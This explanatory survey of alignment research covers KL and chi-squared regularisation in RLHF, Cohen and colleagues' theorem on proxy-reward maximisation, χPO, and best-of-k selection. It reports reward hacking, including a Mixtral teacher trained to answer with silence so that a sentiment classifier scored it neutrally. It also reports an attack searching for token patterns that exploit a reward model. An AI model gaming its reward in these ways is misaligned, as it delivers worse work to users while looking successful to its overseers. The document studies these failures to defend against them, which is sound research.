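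Optimisation can also itself produce heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attack searched for token patterns that exploit a reward model. The resulting rewards had heavier tails than a normal distribution. With a KL penalty, a separate reward standing in for the true one rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew, whereas with penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so limiting one is the same as limiting the other.

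### When the base model only predicts the trusted policy

The KL penalty can also fail because of the base model. A developer may want the trained model to behave like a trusted person, but the penalty can only keep it close to a model that predicts that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model can stay close to the predictor without staying close to the person.

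Suppose a trusted mathematician never cites an invented theorem, and the base model does so 1% of the time but otherwise matches the mathematician. The KL divergence from the mathematician to the base model is only 0.01 nats, so the base model is an excellent predictor by the usual measure. If a trained model is identical to the base model, the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model is zero. But the divergence from the trained model to the mathematician is infinite, because the trained model sometimes cites invented theorems and the mathematician never does.

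Their main theorem concerns situations that the training data doesn't cover. It idealises the base model as a weighted average of all computer programs that could have produced the trusted person's behaviour, where each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Each such program has a counterpart that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising the proxy reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the counterpart has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. After the event, a trained model can maximise the proxy reward indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the base model of at most Δ bits.

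If Δ is 100, the KL divergence is at most 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions. Δ is small when the event and the reward function are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how safely the trusted person behaves. More data helps very little, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

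A base model can be weak in this way even if its average accuracy is nearly perfect. It has to leave some probability on behaviour that it can't rule out in new situations, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that behaviour. A chi-squared penalty penalises this amplification much more heavily than KL does. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is a worse choice than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation is limited, only actions that maximise the proxy reward become more probable, even if the base model is the trusted policy.

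### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers set a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, because they had found a fixed KL penalty hard to tune. The penalty was either too weak to matter once the model found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the model learned nothing.

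With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student's reply was empty too, and the classifier rated it as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time.

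GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer with the same total KL budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. A low KL divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation.

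A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always behave in a way that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. The trained teacher was therefore probably further from the human writers than from the model that imitates them.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises the reward. Mixtral is also far from the theorem's ideal predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

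### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one explanation gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator gives them 60% and 30%. With the remaining 10% probability, it asks a person for help.

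If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. A model's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. A model within that limit can't do anything the person would never do.

The set includes the true explanation at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if the cut-off for a plausible explanation is below δ times the true explanation's initial weight. A low initial weight therefore requires a larger set, which causes more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests eventually become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

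Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because computing the imitator exactly is intractable. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophic outcomes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important explanations. They also accept that any such limit could prevent some superhuman performance.

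### How KL penalties do in practice

KL penalties often work with suitable settings. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a policy trained with a well-chosen KL penalty beat the base policy and nearly matched one trained with a chi-squared penalty. Some of the benefit may come from the course of training rather than the final optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a method that periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with the current trained model. By the formula for π\*, two rounds at strength β should give the same result as one round at β/2. The proxy rewards were similar, but replacing the base model led to a significantly higher true reward, which the formula doesn't explain.

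Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed the penalty in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π\* so that the reward equals β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant, then trains π to give the preferred answers higher rewards. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀), which is equivalent to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

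The added term limits how much training can amplify an answer. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, a KL penalty alone allows an answer to become up to about 485 million (e²⁰) times as probable as before. With both penalties, the limit is on the order of 21 times.

The guarantee compares the trained model with any target policy a developer might want to match. With n comparisons and a set Π of possible models, the shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant, at most

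$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = 1 + \chi^2(\text{target}\|\text{base})$$

C measures how well the base model covers the target's answers. If the base model gives a good answer with probability p and the target is the same model restricted to good answers, C is 1/p. Reducing p from one half to one in a thousand therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 500. The factor of 500 assumes that β is tuned to C, which the developer doesn't know. With a general-purpose β, the number of comparisons grows with C², and the factor is 250,000. The guarantee also requires that people's choices follow a standard model based on a single underlying reward, that Π contains the best model under the combined penalty, and that the rewards implied by the models in Π are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

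A simplified version of the paper's example shows the difference. The base model gives a safe answer (true reward 0.5) half the time, and a good answer (reward 1) and a bad answer (reward 0) 5% of the time each. All other answers earn 0. The comparisons happen to include neither the good nor the bad answer, and the learner mixes them up. At β = 0.1, the model trained with the KL penalty gives the bad answer 94% of the time and earns an average of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the base model. With the combined penalty, the model gives the safe answer 72% of the time and earns 0.36. A larger β would protect the KL model from this mistake but would also hold it closer to the base model.

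Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summarising posts with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the variation between runs. The chi-squared term mattered when training was longer or the penalty was weaker, but χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

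### Choosing among the base model's answers

A developer can also leave the base model unchanged, sample several answers and choose one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a learner can choose well without knowing the reward in advance. They assume that each answer is either good or bad, and that the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ to almost every question. The learner sees training questions with k sampled answers each, with each answer marked good or bad. It must then pick a good answer from k new ones to an unseen question.

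The method learns to compare answers in pairs. For a new question, it compares every pair and returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose there are B bad answers and the method correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad answer. Each good answer then wins at least B times, and a bad answer can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones, so the answer with the most wins is good.

Learning to mark each answer as good or bad before choosing one can fail where this method works. In one example, the answers to each question have a fixed order and are good up to a cutoff that varies unpredictably between questions. No marking rule learned from earlier questions can locate the cutoff for a new one. Choosing the sampled answer that comes earliest in that order still works if the sample contains a good answer.

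For a failure rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ over the training data, these numbers are enough:

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}, \qquad m \approx \frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here m is the number of training questions, and constants and logarithmic factors are omitted. The alignment dimension d measures how varied the possible rewards are. It is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of winners is possible. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when d is finite, provided the true reward is among those the learner considers.

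Choosing from k sampled answers can also make any answer at most k times as probable as before, because an answer can't be chosen unless it is in the sample. If γ is 20% and ε is 5%, k = 19 is enough. The nonsensical proof with a probability of one in a million would then be chosen at most 19 times in a million, and overrating it by 1,000 points would add at most 0.019 to the average proxy reward.

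A weaker base model needs many more samples and labels. If γ falls from 20% to 2%, k rises from 19 to 185 and the number of training questions rises about 95-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors. Someone also has to mark all k answers to each training question, so the method suits proofs that mathematicians can check, even if they can't check them all. If the base model never produces a correct proof for some type of problem, the assumption fails for that type, and choosing among the model's answers can't help.
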